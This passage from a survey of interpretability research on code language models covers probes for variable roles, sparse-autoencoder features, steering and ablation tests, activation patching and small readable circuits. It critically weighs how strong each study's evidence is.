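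The 126,926 files are in C, C++, JavaScript and Python, plus 53 in Ruby. The rules gave a role to 49% of the 3.5 million variables. The table shows how many variables received each role, and how well the labels agreed with the human annotator's on the 660 variables that were checked.

| Role | Variables labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 1,299,987 | 83.0% | 60.7% |
| Temporary | 254,441 | 82.9% | 59.2% |
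| Container | 88,712 | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| Walker | 41,686 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Stepper | 37,006 | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| Most-recent holder | 10,834 | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| One-way flag | 7,197 | 100% | 80.8% |
| Gatherer | 4,794 | 90.0% | 72.0% |
| Most-wanted holder | 1,499 | 90.5% | 100% |
| Organizer | 747 | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| Follower | 724 | 90.0% | 81.8% |

Most rows are based on 20 to 35 labelled variables, so a single disagreement can change the precision by up to 5 points. Some disagreements may arise because the annotator had to choose one role per variable, while the rules can assign several. There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would agree.

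Missed roles are the bigger problem for the probes. A probe that correctly detects a role the rules missed is marked wrong. The rules gave no role to 324 of the 660 variables, while the annotator gave no role to 232, so the rules missed a role for at least 92 variables. The share in the whole corpus is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included likely misses, such as variables named `best` that had no most-wanted-holder label.

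### Whether a probe can read the role

The study used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, with public SAEs for four layers of each. For each role, Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They used 5,321 matched pairs for training, 9,547 for choosing settings and cut-offs, and 4,238 for testing. The probes used the model's activations at the inserted mention of the variable, as in `print(total)`. Their average AUROC on the test pairs was about 0.91.

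To find out how much the surface of the code gives away, the researchers trained two classifiers without a language model. One received only the characters of the variable's name, and the other received the text of the program up to the point where the probe reads. They then took 100 test pairs per role and replaced the variables' names with neutral ones:

| Method | AUROC with original names | AUROC with neutral names |
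|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Text of the code | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than with neutral names | 0.878 to 0.887 |

The probes therefore depend very little on the variable's own name, though renaming it changed about one in nine of their yes-or-no decisions. The renaming left comments and all other names in place.

The text classifier comes closer to the probes for some roles. For most-wanted holders, its average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes. Average precision summarizes precision over all possible cut-offs, and a constant score would get 0.5 here. The classifier's high score is unsurprising, since code that keeps the best value usually contains a comparison followed by an assignment, or a call to `max`.

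### Ranking the edits correctly but labelling them wrongly

A stricter test uses edits that remove the role. Vasson and colleagues changed `total += result` to `total = result`, which makes `total` a most-recent holder, or to a running maximum, which makes it a most-wanted holder. After language models reviewed the edits, the researchers had 1,698 pairs of original and edited programs. The reviewers were not blind to the role each edit was supposed to remove.

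The text classifier ranked the original above its edited version in 75.0% of pairs. The name classifier scored exactly 50%, because the edits do not change the name and ties count as half.

As mentioned earlier, the probes ranked 81% to 88% of the pairs correctly, but at the fixed cut-offs they still assigned the lost role to 68% to 71% of the edited versions. Four invented pairs, with a cut-off of 0.5, show how both results can hold:

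| Pair | Score of the original | Score of the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The original scores higher than its edited version in three of the four pairs, but three of the four edited versions also score above 0.5.

The likely reason is that the researchers chose the cut-off to separate variables that have the role from matched variables in other programs, which may differ in their starting value, their surrounding code and how they change. An edited variable differs only in its operation. It still starts at zero and changes inside the same loop, so its score falls only part of the way.

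The probes recognized more than 90% of the originals at these cut-offs, as calculated from the reported figures. A higher cut-off would reject more edited versions but also more originals. In the example, a cut-off of 0.75 would reject all four edited versions and two of the four originals. Someone using such a probe to find gatherers would get many variables that merely look like gatherers.

### Why the reading position matters

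Vasson and colleagues also trained separate probes at three positions in the second of the four layers. The table gives the share of pairs in which each probe ranked the original above the edited version.

| Where the probe reads | Original ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The variable's name in the original statement | 49.5% to 59.4% |
| The end of the statement | 79.0% to 91.5% |
| The inserted mention | 85.6% to 92.0% |

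The programs with `total += result` and `total = result` are identical up to and including the name `total`, so their hidden states at that name are identical and no probe could distinguish them. Any probe accuracy above 50% must come from edits that also change earlier text.

The probes did nearly as well at the end of the statement, where the program is unmodified, so the role signal does not depend on the inserted line. A researcher who had probed only at the variable's name could have concluded that the models do not represent what the variable does.

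### Differences between languages, and asking the model directly

The average over roles hides large differences. For example, the AUROC for steppers was 0.972 in Python but 0.682 in JavaScript. In some comparisons, the languages also differ in how programmers write the role. All the test walkers that go through elements directly, as `x` does in `for x in items`, came from Python, while 49 of the 50 that follow links between nodes came from C or C++. A difference between these two groups could be due to the language or to the way the role is written.

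The researchers also asked twelve pretrained models, including four of the five above, whether a variable had a given role. They gave each model the definition, the code and up to eight solved examples. Gemma 3 27B did best, answering correctly 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the smallest Llama model was close to chance. Gemma's average precision was 0.772, while probes on the smaller models averaged 0.90. The test sets differ, but probes apparently identify a variable's role better than the models do when asked.

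The models did relatively badly on fixed values, most-recent holders and temporaries. These are three of the four roles for which the rules missed the most cases in the human check. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

The study provides good evidence that the role, as the rules define it, can be read from the hidden states, at least once the model has processed the whole statement. It does not include a probe on an untrained model, which would show how much of the score comes from hidden states retaining recent tokens. The text classifier partly fills this gap, but it is a much simpler method than a network with random weights.

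### What the autoencoder keeps

Vasson and colleagues trained three more kinds of predictor on the same pairs, each given less of the hidden state. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the five models.

| Predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Original ranked above edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.906–0.913 | 81.3%–87.7% |
| Probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 73.9%–78.4% |
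| Probe on 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72.2%–75.3% |
| Single SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62.2%–71.3% |

The drop from hidden state to reconstruction measures information that the SAE loses, because the reconstruction has as many numbers as the hidden state and the probe is of the same kind. On the edited pairs, the drop was 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points. For all five models, the 95% interval, which the researchers estimated by resampling groups of related files, excluded zero.

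Some loss of information is expected. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Changing `+=` to `=` probably shifts the hidden state only a little, and the training loss penalizes an SAE only slightly for losing small shifts.

The researchers ranked the features on the training pairs and kept the best 64 for each role, out of at least 16,384 per layer. AUROC hardly changed from its value on the SAE reconstruction, so most of the role information that the SAE preserves is available from 64 features per role.

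Going from 64 features to one causes the largest drop in AUROC, about 10 to 13 points. The role is spread over several features, so no single one identifies it as well as the full set does.

The classifier that used only the text of the code ranked 75.0% of the edited pairs correctly, about as many as the 64-feature SAE probes and more than the single SAE features in every model.

The descriptions of the best single features help explain why those features do badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the feature chosen for gatherers is described as "initialization to zero", and the one for one-way flags as "boolean data types". Both descriptions fit code that often surrounds the role, not the role itself. The same feature, "assignment with value", was chosen for both followers and most-recent holders. High activation predicts a most-recent holder, and low activation predicts a follower.

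The feature for one-way flags reached an AUROC of 0.949 on matched pairs but 0.354 on the edited programs, which is worse than chance because the feature was usually more active on programs that had lost the flag. This could happen if an edit made the variable switch back to `False`, which adds another Boolean value near the reading position. The feature for most-wanted holders, described as "highest or lowest extremes", fell from 0.848 to 0.474. It is also active on ordinary prose about finding the lowest fares.

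The study therefore found no SAE feature that represents a role. These results don't show whether the models have a dedicated direction for each role. The probe may be adding up other directions, such as ones for "starts at zero" and "augmented assignment", as in the earlier example of loop variables.

The public SAEs may also have missed a role direction that exists, because some roles are rare. Gatherers, for example, make up only about one in 735 variables in the corpus.

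### Removing and adding features

For the interventions, Vasson and colleagues had three Gemma models write solutions to exercises from MBPP, then applied the role rules to the generated code. They tested 31 SAE features covering five roles and compared each with ten random SAE features from the same layer.

To remove a feature, the researchers took its direction out of the model's weights. They did this for exercises where both the reference solution and the model's own solution contained the role, and counted how often the role disappeared. The "passed" columns show how many of those changed programs also passed the exercise's three tests.

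| Model | Role disappeared | And the new program passed | And the original had passed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 (45%) | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 (66%) | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 (70%) | 15 | 13 |

A role also disappears when removing a feature breaks the program. For gatherers in Gemma 3 4B, the programs from before and after removal both parsed without errors in only 4 of 30 pairs. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature chosen for most-wanted holders eliminated the role every time, but so did removing at least one of the random features. Removing the feature for gatherers eliminated that role more often than removing any of its random controls, but it also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 33 percentage points.

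To test adding a role, the researchers used exercises where the reference solution contained the role and the model's solution did not. On half of these exercises, they found the strength that most often produced the role, then tested that strength on the other half. The five features they highlight in Gemma 2 2B produced the missing role in at most 19% of cases.

Adding the stepper feature changed the structure of the code more than it changed the variable's role. Among programs that parsed, the share calling `range` rose by 20.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9.3 points in Gemma 3 4B.

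The fairest measure is how often the role changed and the program also passed. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen features were ahead of the random ones:

| Model | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 0.9 |

The chosen features were slightly ahead every time, but all six 95% intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no advantage.

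Individual successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. In one case, a program that only returned 0 became a working search for the most frequent item, with a new most-wanted holder in it. Across 292 combinations of feature and exercise in the two smaller models, eight programs went from failing to passing. The intended role did not appear in at least two of the eight, so it cannot be what fixed them.

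### Letting the strength be zero

In the Gemma 2 correctness experiment, Tahimic and Cheng chose a steering strength without counting the programs it broke. Vasson and colleagues took broken programs into account in a smaller experiment. For each role and model, they used twelve exercises to choose a strength of 0%, 1%, 3% or 10% of the typical length of the hidden states, where 0% means no steering. They ruled out any strength that caused a net loss of working programs, then tested the chosen strength on twelve other exercises.

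Of the eleven combinations of model and role, ten came out at zero. The exception was the most-wanted holder in Gemma 2 2B, at 10%. Five test exercises were eligible:

| Direction added | Role produced | Role produced and tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's weights | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SAE feature | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Random direction | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Random SAE feature | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

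The probe and the SAE feature seem to push the model towards code with the role. But only one of those programs worked in each case, and a random direction also produced one that worked.

The study therefore doesn't establish that the models use a representation of variable roles when they write code, and it is weak evidence that they don't. The larger removal experiment had only 32 distinct exercises for Gemma 2 2B, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Gemma 3 4B solved just 14 of the 121 exercises without intervention, which left few correct solutions in which to look for changes that preserve correctness.

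Another weakness is that most of the interventions used single SAE features, which were the worst of the four predictors of the role. If the model relies on the role but combines several directions to track it, changing only one of them could fail.

Patching activations between the original and edited programs at the end of the changed statement would test more directly whether later layers use what the model computed about the update.

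## From a located direction to an account of the computation

Suppose a probe finds a direction at layer 10 for "this variable accumulates values". The direction passes the tests on edited programs, and adding it makes the model write accumulating loops more often than adding random directions of the same length does. This evidence would justify the claim that, on these prompts, adding the direction at layer 10 makes accumulating loops more likely. It would not justify the claim that the model works out at layer 10 whether a variable should accumulate and uses the result to choose the next token.

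The steering experiment does not show which heads and MLPs write the direction, which later ones read it, or how it affects the next token. It also does not show whether the model uses this route without steering. For variable roles, the evidence does not even support a specific effect of steering on working code, because Vasson and colleagues found no clear advantage over random directions among programs that passed their tests.

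To fill this gap, researchers look for a circuit, meaning the components that produce a behaviour and the connections between them.

### Following a misleading word through the model

Patching, which copies hidden states from one program's run into another's, can trace where information goes. Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. In one function of each set, the names and comments agree with the code. In the other two, a small change makes them conflict, such as changing "even" to "odd" in the description or `0` to `1` in the code. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted each function's output.

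The conflicts lowered the share of correct predictions by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many wrong answers matched what the misleading words suggested. This drop is probably larger than it would be on ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only functions that misled at least one of the four models.

They then patched one place at a time and measured how far each patch moved the answer from one version's towards the other's.

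| Place patched | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Share of the difference recovered (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The method nearly guarantees high values for the changed words and the last token. Patching a changed word after an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word in the text, and the last token's state near the final layer almost determines the answer.

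The tokens in between are more informative. In half of the runs, at most one of them had a substantial effect. When the description changed from "even" to "odd", one token with such an effect in Qwen2.5-7B was the `0` in the code, which is the same in both versions. The model apparently combines the description with the code at that token. The 0.52 is partly due to selection, since Abdelsalam and colleagues ignored patches that recovered less than 30% and took the best layer for each token.

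The same pattern appeared when the models wrote unit tests, with one more stage in which the misleading information reached tokens of the test the model had just written before it reached the expected value. Abdelsalam and colleagues note that their method locates the tokens and layers involved but not the attention heads or MLPs responsible.

### When a patch works through a route the model does not use

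Patching only part of a hidden state adds another risk, because a direction can control the output when patched even if the model never uses it in ordinary runs. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if a variable accumulates and −1 if it does not, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second number, but it is 0 in every ordinary program.

A researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The reading is 0.71 for the source state (1, 0) and −0.71 for the base state (−1, 0). The patch therefore adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the base state and produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the later layers respond and the answer may change. Patching either number alone would have left the second number at 0, and the later layers would not have responded.

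Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of result as an interpretability illusion in 2023. The risk is greatest when researchers train a subspace to change the answer, as Campos and colleagues did for verdicts on code, because training favours any direction that has this effect. Researchers can expose the problem by patching the parts of the direction separately or by checking which components write and read it.

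### Heads that close parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied which components choose the number of closing parentheses. Their prompts ask the model to print a number, with up to three nested calls to `str`. After `print(str(str(str(512`, for example, the model has to produce four closing parentheses, which its tokenizer treats as a single token. All seven models, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters, were always right when one or two parentheses were needed, but the four GPT-2 models were never right when four were needed.

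For each attention head and many MLP neurons, Rai and colleagues computed which of the four closing tokens the component's output favours. Of CodeLlama-7B's 1,024 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate on exactly one of the four lengths, six on two, and one on all four. Accuracy on a single length doesn't show that a head counts, since a head that always favours `)` would be right every time one parenthesis is needed. The head that was accurate on all four lengths was almost always right, while the whole model was right 96% of the time.

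Rai and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. On HumanEval's 164 problems, amplifying 20 heads hardly changed the number solved by CodeLlama (from 50 to 49) or Pythia (from 17 to 18), but Llama 2 improved from 19 to 28. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain reliable components but that unreliable ones outweigh them. The parentheses prompts all have the same artificial form, so the improvement may be smaller on real code.

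The study explains only the last step, in which certain heads push towards the right token. It doesn't explain how the model computes the number of open calls. Components that do this earlier work can also be poor targets for steering. Amplifying five such heads along with the reliable ones lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

Pythia-6.9B also showed that finding one working set of heads does not rule out others. Two sets of four heads, with none in common, each brought the model to about 100%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* therefore uses two scores to judge a circuit, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines them as follows:

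- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour when every other component is fixed at its average activation. A perfect score is 1.
- Completeness asks how much of the behaviour remains after removing the circuit. A perfect score is 0.

Suppose the model's score for the right token is 5, and it falls to 1 when every component is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves a score of 3, its completeness is (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so the model has another route to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found such cases in a small story-writing model. Of the 16 circuits, each with 20 neurons, 14 reproduced at least 95% of the predicted token's probability, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11.

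### Circuits small enough to read

The most complete accounts come from models trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

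"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" uses 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. The circuit for each task is the smallest one found that reaches a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right continuation, when everything outside it is held at its average activation. The circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else severely harmed performance.

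The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
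3. The copied signal makes the matching mark more likely as the next token.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a cut-off to that average. The table shows how this works if every bracket, number, comma, comment mark and line break is one token and the cut-off is 0.3.

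| Code so far | Opening brackets | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2` | 1 of 4 tokens | 0.25 | `]` | `]` |
| `[[1, 2` | 2 of 5 tokens | 0.40 | `]]` | `]]` |
| `[[` and ten numbers | 2 of 21 tokens | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| the comment `# [[[`, then `[1, 2` | 4 of 9 tokens | 0.44 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the full model made them. Long nested lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. The correct predictions meet the highest level of evidence that Shi and colleagues distinguish, because nobody had used the predicted behaviour to build the account.

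A third circuit tracks whether the variable `current` is a set or a string, so the model can continue with `.add` or `+=`. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head finds the token the name was copied to and copies the type from it. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of the one for quotation marks.

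These explanations rely on sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues picked those three because they looked simple. In harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things.

A circuit that explains how a model performs one task may not explain what its parts do outside that task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a follow-up study, therefore tests whether single weights can be understood on the full training data.

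To connect their results with ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' hidden states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar change for colons had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

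### Attribution graphs for code correctness

Attribution graphs can be built for ordinary models, but each graph describes a simplified version of its model. The method replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input. Error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. The graph connects each feature to the later features it influences. If a feature with an activation of 2 writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a feature in the next layer reads along (1, 0), the connection has a strength of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, ignoring normalization. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

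In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote. They summarized each graph with statistics, such as its number of features and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier on these statistics to predict whether the line is correct. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while measures of the model's confidence mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

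The labels may explain much of this result. GPT-4o labelled the lines under a rule that once a line breaks the task's requirements, every later line also counts as wrong, so wrong lines gather at the ends of programs. If one ten-line program has its first mistake at line 4, another has it at line 7, and a third has no mistakes, using the line number as the score gives an AUROC of 0.82 across the three. Graphs also tend to have more features when the model has processed more text, so the classifier could be picking up the line's position. He and colleagues report no baseline that uses position alone.

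They also say that the signs of correctness are shared across languages, but classifiers trained on one language and tested on another scored only 0.53 to 0.62.

In one example, He and colleagues went beyond prediction and changed a feature. The model had written `high = mid` in a binary search, so the search never finished for the list [5] and the target 3. Setting one feature to zero made the model write `high = mid - 1`, which is correct. They do not report how often such repairs failed or what removing a random feature would do. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment on Gemma 2, removing an unrelated feature fixed 15 wrong programs, so one repair is weak evidence that the graph had found the cause.

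### The same constructs in two models

Each of these accounts starts from one behaviour. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, started instead from a list of 106 Python constructs and looked for the neurons that respond to each in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models. A neuron here is one number in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, then applied the method to two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs:

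1. Write many prompts that contain the construct and vary everything else, such as `for` loops over lists, dictionaries and ranges.
2. Record the MLP outputs at the last token, and count a neuron as active if its value is above 0.5 or below −0.5.
3. Keep only the neurons that are active on all of these prompts.
4. Repeat this with prompts that contain the keyword only in a string, a comment or a name.
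5. Remove the neurons that also respond to the keyword alone.

If neurons 3, 8, 15 and 40 are active for every real `for` loop, but 8 and 40 also respond to the word "for" alone, discarding those two leaves 3 and 15. Wilam calls the share that remains, here 50%, the concept fraction. Neurons 3 and 15 may still not be exclusive to `for` loops, since they could also respond to `while`.

The two models largely agreed on which constructs have a high concept fraction, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Part of the agreement in Python may arise because built-in names such as `print` scored low in both models. In Rust, the groups' average scores were much closer, so differences between groups are less likely to explain the correlation. Rust constructs had concept fractions two to three times as high as Python ones in both models. Wilam suggests that Rust's stricter syntax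 makes its constructs more distinctive.

For both languages, the concept fraction peaked at about layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. As with the tree probes, the peak layer in one model is therefore a poor guide to the peak layer in another.

The exact layers are less certain than they look, because a fraction can be high when very few neurons are involved. In *CSP-Atlas*, the highest figure, 62.5%, came from 10 of 16 neurons across six constructs. In DeepSeek, the circuits for six simple Python statements, including `import` and `break`, were nearly empty before layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layers 6 to 7 for those statements is based on very few neurons. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 could also shift the peak if one model's MLP outputs are larger than the other's.

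Wilam tested Qwen's Python neurons by setting them to zero and comparing the change in the target token's log-probability on real uses of the construct with the change on prompts that only mention the keyword. A value of −0.054 means the probability fell by about 5% more on real uses.

| Construct | Neurons removed | Layer | Selected neurons | Same number of random neurons | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
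| `import` | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| `try` | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
| `while` | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| `assert` | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| function definition | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `for` | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `break` | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

The evidence is strongest for `import` and `assert`, where ablating random neurons had little effect. For `try` and `while`, ablating random sets of the same size shifted the measure by about as much in the opposite direction, so the apparent success could be partly noise. Wilam also chose the layer with the largest effect for each construct. Wilam did no ablations in DeepSeek or on Rust, so the comparison between models has no causal test.

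### Probes that succeed at every layer

Wilam also trained linear probes to separate real uses of 24 Python constructs from prompts that only contain the keyword. The probes were between 97.6% and 99.7% accurate at all 28 layers of Qwen, so their accuracy does not show which layers compute the distinction.

Information that the first layer adds to the residual stream can remain readable in every later layer, whether or not those layers use it. The task is also easy, because a nearby quotation mark or comment sign often gives the answer. The largest ablation effects, by contrast, came at layers 18 to 21.

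The probes also scored above 97% for constructs with fewer than about 20 selected neurons, where ablation had no measurable effect. Wilam concludes that the information about these constructs is spread over many weakly active neurons that the cut-off of 0.5 excludes. The similarities between constructs measured with the probes correlated moderately with those measured with the neuron sets. The highest correlation, 0.645, was at layer 20.

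### Reading a feature's function from the weights

Lists of neurons or features do not explain how each one affects the rest of the model. Liu and Deng propose working this out from the weights, without running the model on any text. They calculate which tokens activate a feature, which tokens it promotes, and how it affects attention in the next layer. An attention head compares a query from one token with a key from another, and the first token attends more strongly to the second when the two match. Multiplying a feature's direction by the head's query weights shows how the feature changes which tokens its own token attends to, and multiplying it by the key weights shows how the feature changes which tokens attend to its own token.

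Suppose an attention head's query weights are (1, 0) and its key weights are (0, 1). A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 to the query of its own token, and a feature with the direction (0, 1) adds 1 to the key of an earlier token. Together they add 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the attention score between the two tokens. Neither feature has to promote any recognizable word, so a description based on the words a feature promotes could miss this effect.

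Removing features usually confirmed Liu and Deng's predictions about which tokens the features promote. Those experiments used general language models and did not cover code concepts.

The attention calculation covers only the next layer, and it treats each feature separately from the rest of the hidden state. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, tracking the type of one variable takes two heads. The first moves a name so that the second can find it. Reading the weights one layer ahead would capture at most one of those steps.
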